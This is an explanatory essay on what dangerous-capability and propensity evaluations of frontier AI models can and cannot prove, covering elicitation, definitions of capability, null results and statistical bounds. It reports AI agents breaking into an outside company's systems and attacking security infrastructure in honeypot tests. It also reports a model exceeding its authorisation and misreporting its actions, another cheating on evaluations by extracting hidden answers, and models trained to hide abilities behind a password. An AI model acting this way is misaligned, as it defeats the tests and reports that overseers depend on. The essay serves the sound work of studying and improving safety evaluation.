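# What testing cannot establish about dangerous AI capabilities and propensities

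## What do tests for dangerous capabilities and propensities measure, and what are they asked to prove?

AI developers and government institutes test the most capable AI models for danger and use the results to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or hold it back. These models are general-purpose, so one that drafts letters may also be able to find flaws in software or explain a laboratory procedure. A list of a model's intended uses doesn't reveal its dangers, so testers have to search for them.

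Researchers typically test a system by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analysing its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some of these tests, known as evaluations, target a *dangerous capability*, an ability that could enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Others target a *propensity*, meaning how a system tends to behave across situations, for instance whether it lies about its work or exceeds its instructions. A model can have a dangerous capability without a propensity to use it, as when it is able to break into a network but never does so unprompted. A model that habitually oversteps its instructions may also be too weak to do much damage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model of September 2026, has one chapter on capabilities and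 another on alignment, the match between a system's behaviour and human intentions.

Much of this work is *black-box testing*, in which the tester sees the system's inputs and outputs but not its internal workings.

### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a fixed set of questions. One such set covers virology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models have surpassed PhD-level experts at helping to develop laboratory protocols. The document came out of a May 2026 conference and has more than a hundred contributors from developers, government institutes, universities and civil society.

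A model that answers questions well may still fail to carry out a plan, so testers also build agent tasks. In these, the model acts on a simulated environment through a *scaffold*, software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. One demanding example is Zero Energy, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December 2026. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The model starts on an attacker's machine with no login credentials for the company's systems and has to gain administrative control of the research computers. AISI did not deliberately build in a route to that goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber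 range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Expert red-teaming is less structured, with specialists choosing how to attack the system and following up whatever looks promising. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

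Human trials, or uplift studies, measure how much access to a model changes people's performance on a task, which tests of the model alone cannot measure. Researchers give one group access to the model, withhold it from another and compare the results. Some AI laboratories have used this design to test whether models improve people's ability to plan biological attacks.

To study propensities, testers stage a situation and watch what the model does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a "honeypot", or staged temptation, that the company built after agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, in July 2026 instead of solving their assigned problems. OpenAI put the hardest tasks from that evaluation in a simulated environment where a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production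 safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

All of these results depend on *elicitation*, the work of drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the non-profit evaluator METR, lists an intention to avoid underestimating a model's full capabilities among the elements that developers' policies share. Developers may not achieve this. Even after the Astra models had solved Zero Energy, AISI noted that a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could improve the results.

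### One success against every possible use

The claim that *some* way of using a model produces a given harm is what logicians call an existential claim, and a single success proves it. To claim that *no* way of using the model produces that harm is to make a universal claim, which covers every prompt, tool and user, including people the testers will never meet.

The difference can be written down. Let *C* be the set of all conditions in which someone could use the model, and let *h(c)* be the worst harm that the model can produce under conditions *c*. Testers try a finite part of *C*, here called *T*, and record the worst outcome that they see. Then:

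worst outcome seen ≤ maximum of *h(c)* over *T* ≤ maximum of *h(c)* over *C*

The left-hand inequality holds because a model's output varies from run to run, so a harmful response that is possible under the tested conditions may not appear in the testers' runs. The right-hand one holds because *T* is only a part of *C*. A score is a lower bound on the worst case in the sense that further testing can raise the worst outcome seen but never lower it.

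Bengio and colleagues draw the same conclusion in the Singapore Consensus, and add that most risk evaluations are therefore biased towards underestimating worst-case risk. They give the example of OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025, which reportedly failed to identify excessive flattery in GPT-4o, and the model then affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. They also cite a public competition in which participants found more than 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 AI systems in production. Neither case shows how often testers overlook dangers, but both involve systems that were already in public use.

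The lower bound is only as reliable as the test behind it, and some tests overstate what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the answers in its training data, so it assembled 20 more recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. This check strengthened the original finding, but it could have shown that the score was inflated.

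The successful runs in Zero Energy likewise prove only that the models could compromise that network under the conditions tested. A mistake in the router's configuration gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the test did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. The test alone could not support that second judgement, which draws on his agency's knowledge of ordinary security practice.

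AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. AISI now treats the results as a minimum and thinks the models can probably do more.

A propensity score can also be a lower bound on the worst case and yet far above the average. The 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from honeypot situations that OpenAI designed to tempt a model. The rate in everyday office work could be tiny, and a stranger situation could provoke worse behaviour than the honeypot did. OpenAI states that the figures describe behaviour under the test conditions, without cyber safeguards, and not normal production use. The same restriction applies to Astra's score of zero.

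The Singapore Consensus states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour", and that established evaluation methods cannot provide high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks. Testers can uncover more of a model's abilities by examining a version without its trained refusals, giving it better tools, or making small changes to its internal weights and activations to bring out suppressed abilities. These steps raise the lower bound on what the model can do, but they do not establish an upper bound.

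The Consensus states expert agreement on research priorities, and people who set research priorities have some reason to stress what remains unsolved. But its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which rely on these tests. Outside evaluators hold a similar view but do not dismiss the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR how difficult it is to conclude much from results beyond the specific settings tested. He also thought there was "pretty strong evidence" that current systems are not gaming their tasks to serve some very long-term goal.

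### What hangs on the results

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties duties to capability thresholds. The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At "Critical" it must have safeguards in place during development too, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

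- It can find and build working attacks on previously unknown flaws, of all severity levels, in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level of cyber capability for Astra, a model then still in development. OpenAI meant that its evidence no longer supported the claim that Astra lacked this capability. Under its framework, that was enough to act on, even without a finding that Astra had the capability. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of it as an agent.

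By 1 September OpenAI had positive evidence from expert-led assessments, in which Astra had found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. One attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical model. Two days later it released Astra with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

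The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies had already added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Requiring safeguards when testing cannot rule out a danger puts the burden of proof on whoever claims a model is safe. Once a developer concedes that a model can do the damage, it has to prove two more universal claims, that safeguards will stop everyone from using the capability and that the model will never use it unprompted.

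OpenAI's case for releasing Astra included jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI relied on further layers such as automated classifiers and account monitoring to catch what the model let through. The percentage applies only to the prompts tested and doesn't set an upper limit on what a patient attacker could achieve with their own. Outside testers had little time to look for unexpected failures in any domain. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates biological capabilities, had four business days with Astra before release, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary.

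Later in September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of the results of propensity tests. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised scope and in how it reported its work to users. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy", persisting more when a task became difficult, but that such persistence can also lead a model to exceed its authorisation.

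Observed failures were enough to justify holding GPT-6.1 Astra back. No set of observed successes justifies a release as strongly, yet developers have to base their decisions on such a set. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a safety review before each new stage, from sandboxed research to use by employees and then by the public. It also mentioned the introduction of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's determination that the model is Critical in cybersecurity and is the first it has deployed externally at the High level for AI self-improvement.

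### Weak, moderate and strong safety claims

Some safety claims go further beyond the test results than others. OpenAI's report that Astra attempted no break-in during the honeypot tests is a weak claim, because it covers only what happened under stated conditions. Little besides a fault in the test or the record could make it false.

A moderate claim extends test results to a limited part of the real world. For example, OpenAI believes, based on retrospective testing, that its July 2026 production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. This claim covers one kind of event and one set of safeguards. It holds if the tests resembled the incident in the respects that mattered, which outsiders could check if they had the records.

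A strong safety claim gives a specific, very small probability of severe harm across all the conditions in which a system will be used. One example would be the claim that, during a year of public release and counting every user, tool and jailbreak, a model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of enabling an attack that shuts down a national power grid. OpenAI's judgement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" is as broad as a strong claim, since it covers everyone who will use the released model. But it gives no probability, so it is hard to say what evidence, short of the harm itself, would count against it.

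## Is having a dangerous capability a definite fact about a model?

OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, like most rules of this kind, depends on what a model *can* do. But a model might break into a network only once in 10,000 attempts, only when an expert writes the prompt, or only after further training. In these cases, whether it can break in depends on what "can" means.

### Success if the model tried

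Philosophers have long analysed human abilities with a conditional: a person can swim if she would swim when she tried to. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply the idea to AI. Roughly, they say a model can do X if it would reliably succeed when it "tried" to.

The account relies on a distinction from cognitive science between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who is confused by the wording of a question and so fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs. A language model may similarly fail because it can't answer in the required format, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the competence.

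For Harding and Sharadin, the model is the trained network alone. The prompt, the software around the network and the procedure for choosing each word are "background conditions", which a tester may vary. They then propose that a model can do X if there are some background conditions under which the following holds reliably across a range of relevant problems:

*if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at doing X, then the output succeeds at X.*

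A model is "trying" to do a task, in this sense, if that explanation best predicts what it will do when a tester changes the input. This requires no wish or effort. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rewording the question should not. If the prompt also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question, changing the number will make no difference, which shows that the model was not adding. Testers discard the outputs that fail such checks and calculate the success rate from the rest.

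On this account, a model's refusal is not evidence that it lacks a capability. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries to fulfill them, not what would happen if it tried. A perfect filter on the model's outputs would make the combined system unable to deliver harmful content, but the model itself would still be able to produce it.

The account is open to the old Lehrer-Chisholm objection. Someone with a severe fear of blood might be unable to bring herself to start stitching a wound, even though she would stitch it neatly if she tried. It seems wrong to say that she can stitch the wound. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, attributes the force of the objection to the structure of analyses based on trying. Harding and Sharadin consider the objection for a model trained so well that no prompt could ever get it to try to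 write hate speech. They mention a possible amendment requiring that some action leading to X be practically available to the model. They would measure availability by the probability that the model produces text carrying out that action, which makes having a capability a matter of degree. Testers would also struggle to confirm that no prompt could ever get a model to try, because that is a claim about every possible prompt.

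### A summary of behaviour over chosen tasks

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) define capability without referring to whether the model tries. They start from a task family *T*, the set of all tasks a claim is meant to cover. Each task consists of a source of test items and a judge that scores the model's responses. Repeated runs give a distribution of scores for each task. A capability is any summary that depends only on those distributions across *T*.

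Suppose *T* is the task of breaking into each of 1,000 company networks, and a model always succeeds against ten of them and never against the others. Its average success rate is 1%, but its success rate in the worst case for defenders is 100%. Both figures are capabilities under the definition and facts about the model. They differ because they summarise the same behaviour in different ways.

This definition is exact enough for Wu and colleagues to prove theorems about what finite testing can establish. But whoever applies it has to choose the tasks, the judge and the summary. A company that sells a model to accountants and an agency worried about power stations could choose different tasks and reach opposite conclusions about the same model without either being mistaken.

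Some researchers instead treat a capability as a hidden quantity that they infer from scores, as psychologists infer a person's verbal ability from a test. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight such quantities for each AI system, including language and action planning, each with a 95% interval. The estimates depend on a statistical model of which capabilities each test item demands, so a different statistical model could produce a different profile from the same answers.

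### A lookup table, a lucky guess and an expert's prompt

A program that stores the correct answers to the 500 questions of a virology test, and returns nothing for any other input, would score 100% on that test. By Harding and Sharadin's standard it can't do virology, because it returns nothing if a question is slightly reworded. By Wu and colleagues' standard it has perfect capability if *T* contains only those 500 questions, but almost none if *T* covers virology in general.

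Memorisation makes real models somewhat like the table. Harding and Sharadin cite research which found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset used to test causal reasoning. OpenAI guarded against the same problem by checking Astra's ExploitBench score against newer software flaws.

A lookup table can still be dangerous. If one of its stored answers is a complete, working protocol for making a pathogen, a malicious user can get that protocol from the program even though it cannot do virology. For some harms, the only capability that matters is being able to supply the protocol.

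If one success were enough to establish a capability, the model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would have it, but so would a program that succeeded by pure chance. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that chooses every token (a word or part of a word) at random and so has some chance of writing a working attack on a browser. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of producing one particular 100-token attack is 1 in 10^500. Nobody would call that a capability, so a useful definition needs a minimum success rate.

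*How* high the minimum should be is harder to say. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model solves them within a fixed computing budget. If the probability is vanishingly small, a solution is practically impossible. If it is above a chosen threshold, the model has a stable capability rather than lucky guesses. One success in 10,000 lies between the two. But a user who is free to repeat the attempt can turn a low rate into a high one. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

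1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the probability *p* of success on each attempt is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 10,000 attempts and 95% after 30,000. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run in the Zero Energy network test cost $168. At that price, 10,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million, which is affordable for a government agency but not for a teenager. At one cent per attempt, they would cost $100.

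Repeated attempts only work if the user can easily recognise a success and keep trying after failures. A user can test an attack program on a private copy of the target software and see whether it works. But a laboratory protocol may take weeks to check, and a failed attack on a live network may alert its defenders. A success rate of 1 in 10,000 could therefore be a serious danger in one domain and almost no danger in another.

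The model that needs an expert's prompt seems to meet Harding and Sharadin's definition, which requires only that it succeed under *some* background conditions, such as a good prompt. But a prompt can contain any amount of the work, from "check your answer before submitting it" to a list of the likely weak points to the finished attack, which the model would merely copy. Changing the input can expose outright copying, but it doesn't show how much of the result to credit to the model when the expert did a third of the work.

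Harding and Sharadin separate the claim that a model can do X from the claim that a user can do X with the model, and leave the second for other work. They note that a model that can't create malware alone might still enable inexperienced programmers to create it. The claim about users often matters more for estimating harm, and whether it is true can change while the model stays the same. For example, once someone posts online a prompt that took an expert a month to write, any novice can use it.

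### If unlimited training is allowed

Further training is the hardest case for any simple definition of capability. One such definition counts a model as capable of X if *some* amount of further training would make it succeed reliably at X. But training can change every number inside a network, and, as Harding and Sharadin point out, fine-tuning an existing model does not differ in kind from training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. By this definition, an untrained network with Astra's architecture and random weights already has all of Astra's capabilities, including the dangerous ones, because enough training of the right kind would make it as capable as Astra.

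If a model's capabilities include anything it could learn with an unlimited training budget, almost any network has almost any capability, unless it is too small to hold the skill. This is called the triviality problem, and it means the definition can't separate models that need safeguards from models that don't. Excluding all further training would also be a mistake, because anyone who holds a model's weights can train it, sometimes very cheaply.

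One response is to distinguish training that *elicits* an ability already present from training that *teaches* a new one. Some experiments suggest that the difference is real:

- *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of a performance gap. So small a change leaves little room for teaching a complicated skill from scratch.
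- In *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, 29 worked examples of reasoning were enough to bring out substantial reasoning performance in a version of the Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters. The versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters gained little or got worse, so a small dose of training does not give every network the ability.
- *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and this 2024 work found that a few demonstrations often brought the ability back.

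*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) tries to formalise the distinction between eliciting a capability and teaching it. Accuracy improves with more data in both cases, so we can't tell from a rising score which one took place. The paper proposes measuring excess description length, the amount of generalisable information a model takes in during training. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that when a capability is elicited rather than taught, a few bits of information from a single example can unlock a large share of the model's best performance.

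Distinguishing between eliciting a latent skill and teaching a new one could tell researchers where a skill came from, but it is a poor basis for judging safety. An attacker who can teach a model a dangerous skill for $500 is no less of a threat than one who can elicit it for $500. The distinction matters because latent skills tend to be cheap to elicit, and that low cost creates the danger.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

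Even with the model and the tasks fixed, whether the model has a capability can depend on what counts as success. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks that take humans between a few minutes and a day.

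METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. By cheating it means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR scored such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
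|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The intervals cover only measurement uncertainty under a given scoring rule. More data could narrow them but wouldn't settle which rule to use, because the rules measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solves the task in the permitted way, while counting it as success measures how often the model gets the desired result by any means. An employer who wants software that follows the rules cares more about the lower figure. Someone worried about break-ins has reason to examine the cheating itself, since extracting hidden code from a test environment resembles what an intruder does.

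Discarding the cheating attempts is closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, which keeps only the outputs directed at the task. They warn that the evidence becomes less reliable when few outputs remain. METR's figures support this warning. Removing the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

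METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR reports that it changed no conclusions because of the review. METR's conclusion may well be right, but it assumes that GPT-5.6 Sol did not depart far from the trend, which a direct measurement ought to check.

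### Naming the actor, the budget and the success rate

None of these cases shows that capabilities are unreal or a matter of taste. They show that "model M can do X" is an incomplete sentence. A fuller version would be:

*If actor A set out to achieve X with model M, spending no more than budget B, the probability of success would be at least r.*

The budget includes money, time, number of attempts, and data and computing power for further training. X needs a rule for what counts as success, including whether cheating counts. Once the budget and the rule are specified, the claim is true or false, even if nobody knows which. For example, the claim that someone with access to a model has a 10% chance of taking over a hospital's network within a month might be false for a novice with $1,000 and ordinary access, but true for a government agency with $10 million and the model's weights.

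This formulation keeps the conditional but applies it mainly to people, for whom trying is a familiar notion. It also handles the hard cases. An expert's prompt counts if the actor could write or find it, and one success in 10,000 counts if the actor has the resources to make enough attempts and can recognise the success. The random network doesn't count because nobody with a realistic budget could train it to Astra's level. When the worry is that a model will cause harm unprompted, there is no human actor, so the claim has to specify the tools and time the model would have. We then face again the philosophical question of what it means for a model to try.

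Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* similarly restricts its definition of a capability evaluation, which must produce an upper bound on how badly particular models will score on a measure of risk in a particular deployment. Test scores alone can't establish that bound, so it also requires an argument that the testers are at least as capable as the people they stand in for. Redwood's example is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse the model.

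A result for one actor may not apply to another, but a failure by a stronger actor does apply to weaker ones. If a well-equipped team with $1 million would fail, so would a worse-equipped team with $1,000, provided that the smaller team has no knowledge or access that the larger one lacks. Testers can therefore cover many actors at once by imitating the strongest. But Redwood Research doubts that any developer could imitate the entire machine-learning research community, which is in effect what an open model faces. Testers often have advantages over attackers, such as versions of the model without safety training. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that if the weights leak or the developer publishes them, attackers are in essentially the same position as testers.

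The claim also goes out of date. As training methods and scaffolds improve, $10,000 buys more capability than it did a year earlier, so a model can cross a threshold without changing. Redwood proposes repeating the evaluation as conditions change, but this works only while the developer still controls the model and can respond to a bad result.

OpenAI partly specifies its Critical threshold in this way, since one of the conditions requires the model to find and exploit flaws without human help. But the condition sets no budget or success rate, so two careful testers could agree on every result and still disagree about whether a model meets it.

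### Are propensities stable traits?

People describe models as honest, reckless or lazy, as if these were character traits. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) examines tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. The answers could support a general claim about safety only if they predicted how the model behaves when a scaffold turns it into an agent, and did so across the many situations that the agent meets.

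In one example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, a model learns that it will be replaced and has the chance to copy itself in secret. In a questionnaire, the model reads these facts in a few sentences and answers yes or no. A working agent would find the news in an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. It would have to notice the opportunity for itself and would have many possible actions instead of two. They argue that an answer to the questionnaire is unlikely to represent what the agent would do, though they concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

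*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the value preferences models express in questionnaires can be highly sensitive to how the prompt is phrased. METR believes the cheating rates it observes depend partly on the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of the tasks.

Propensities also seem to depend on the model itself, not just the context. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models with the same kind of agent software and still found more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra in OpenAI's honeypot tests also suggests that the model contributes. A propensity is better understood as a pattern of rates across situations than as a single number. If *p(s)* is the rate of some behaviour in situation *s*, and *w(s)* is that situation's share of real use, the overall rate is the sum of *w(s)* × *p(s)* over all situations.

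A model might cheat in 30% of the coding tasks where it can reach the hidden tests, and never elsewhere. It would then cheat in 15% of tasks at a company where half the tasks offer that opportunity, and in 0.3% at a company where one in a hundred does, although the model and its pattern of behaviour are the same at both. It would be reasonable to call cheating a trait of the model if the rates stayed similar across changes of wording, scaffold and situation, or at least if one model were consistently worse than another across those changes, but a comparison in one setting can't show either.

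A larger budget never makes an attacker less able, so a capability test with a generous budget also covers smaller budgets. Propensity tests have no equivalent "most tempting" situation that covers all the others, because a situation that provokes one model to misbehave may leave another unaffected.

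## How much does it prove when a test finds nothing?

In OpenAI's honeypot tests, Astra never attacked the infrastructure around it. When testers don't find the danger they looked for, the outcome is called a *null result*. How much it should reassure anyone depends on the test's *detection power*, the probability that the test finds the danger if it is there.

### From detection power to belief

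Suppose 200 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability. A test that catches half of the dangerous models and never raises a false alarm will flag 100 of them. The other 900 models pass, and 100 of those are dangerous, so the chance that a model is dangerous falls from 20% before the test to 11% after a pass. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, only 20 of the 820 models that pass are dangerous, or 2.4%.

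Bayes' rule gives the general form. Let *d* be the detection power. A dangerous model passes with probability 1 − *d*, while a harmless model always passes if there are no false alarms. The *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a pass is for a harmless model than for a dangerous one, is therefore

1/(1 − *d*)

A null result divides the odds that a model is dangerous by how many times likelier a safe model is to produce that result than a dangerous one. Suppose safe models always produce a null result, and the chance of danger before the test is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. If the test detects 50% of dangerous models, the ratio is 2, and a null result lowers the odds to 1 to 8, or about 11%. If it detects 90%, the ratio is 10, and the odds fall to 1 to 40, or about 2%. If it detects 1%, the chance falls only from 20% to 19.8%.

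Real tests can also raise false alarms. If a harmless model triggers the test with probability *f*, the ratio becomes (1 − *f*)/(1 − *d*). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint by a single author at the security vendor APIsec, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a red team can draw harmful output from 90% of unacceptably risky models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unacceptably risky fall by a factor of nine. A red team that succeeds against 90% of the risky models and 85% of the acceptable ones looks just as skilled, but its failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5.

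Testers can estimate a test's detection power with a positive control, a model they know has the capability. If the test detects the capability in 18 of 20 runs, its power is about 90% for models of that kind. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them. The estimate will be too high if the new model, unlike the control, recognises the test and behaves differently.

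Detection power also depends on a rule, fixed before the test, for what counts as finding the danger. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what higher score would have counted as crossing the threshold. If no score would have, the test had a detection power of zero and its result shouldn't change anyone's mind. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that developers usually don't explain why their results indicate safety, especially for biological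 threats.

### Blind spots that every trial shares

More trials make a test more likely to find a danger only if each trial has some chance of finding it. Suppose a model can take over a network only when it has a particular software tool, and none of the tests provides that tool. Ten thousand runs would then be no more likely than ten to reveal this ability.

Let *u* be the probability that the whole test suite would miss the danger however long it ran, given that the danger is there. If the suite doesn't have this blind spot, let each independent trial reveal the danger with probability *p*. The chance that a dangerous model passes all *n* trials is

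*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *p*)^*n*

The likelihood ratio is one divided by this number. As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but *u* does not change, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/*u*. In the table below, *p* is 1% and the chance of danger before testing is 20%.

| Clean trials | Ratio with no blind spot | Chance of danger left | Ratio if *u* = 10% | Chance of danger left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
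| 100 | 2.7 | 8.4% | 2.3 | 9.7% |
| 500 | 152 | 0.16% | 9.4 | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | about 23,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 2.4% |

With a 10% blind spot, the second 500 trials add almost no evidence. To bring the 20% down to 1 in 10,000, testers would need a ratio of about 2,500, which requires *u* to be below 0.04%. They need outside evidence to estimate *u*, such as a record of how often earlier suites missed dangers that users later found, because running the suite again can't measure it.

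Adding a second suite with a different blind spot provides more evidence than repeating the first many times. If each suite has a 10% chance of being unable to detect the danger, and the causes are unrelated, both will be unable to detect it only 1% of the time. The most that finding nothing can lower the odds of danger then rises from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100. If the suites share a cause, the limit stays at 10.

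OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three sources of evidence: fixed tests, observation of models in training and real use, and auditor agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave. These check for problems in different places, which should reduce *u*, but they are not fully independent. OpenAI replays real conversations and tasks with simulated tool responses, and acknowledges that a model may notice the environment is artificial, as it may in a fixed test. Kaur makes the same point with information theory. If a model uses one strategy whenever it recognises a test, those tests together can reveal no more about the model than that strategy does.

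### How many clean trials a low failure rate takes

Now assume that there is no blind spot, and that every trial is an independent draw from the conditions of real use with a chance *p* of failure. The probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers who want this to be no more than α need

*n* ≥ ln(1/α)/*p*

For α = 5%, ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so testers need about 3/*p* trials. Reversing the calculation gives the *rule of three*: after *n* clean trials, the failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. That means below 1% after 300 clean trials and below 0.2% after 1,500. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/*n*.

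The 95% means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, 300 trials would produce no failures at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 1%, since that also depends on what we believed before the test.

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 trials are all clean | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
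| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

AdvBench, a widely used test set, contains 520 harmful requests. Passing all of them supports the claim that a model's failure rate is below about 0.6%. A model that fails once in 10,000 such requests would nearly always pass all 520, but it would fail about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million of them daily.

The formula assumes independent trials, but test items often aren't independent. Test suites tend to include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If prompts come in groups of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction divides the sample size by 3.4. The 520 prompts then carry roughly as much information as 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from about 0.6% to about 2%. Kaur treats this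 correction as an approximation. In expert red-teaming, a whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the specialist sends a hundred messages, each building on the last.

Reports sometimes leave unclear whether a failure rate is per prompt or per response. In the 2023 Claude 2 model card, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. As Kaur points out, the company had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but didn't say how many of them were judged more harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the failure rate per response, which matters because users receive individual responses.

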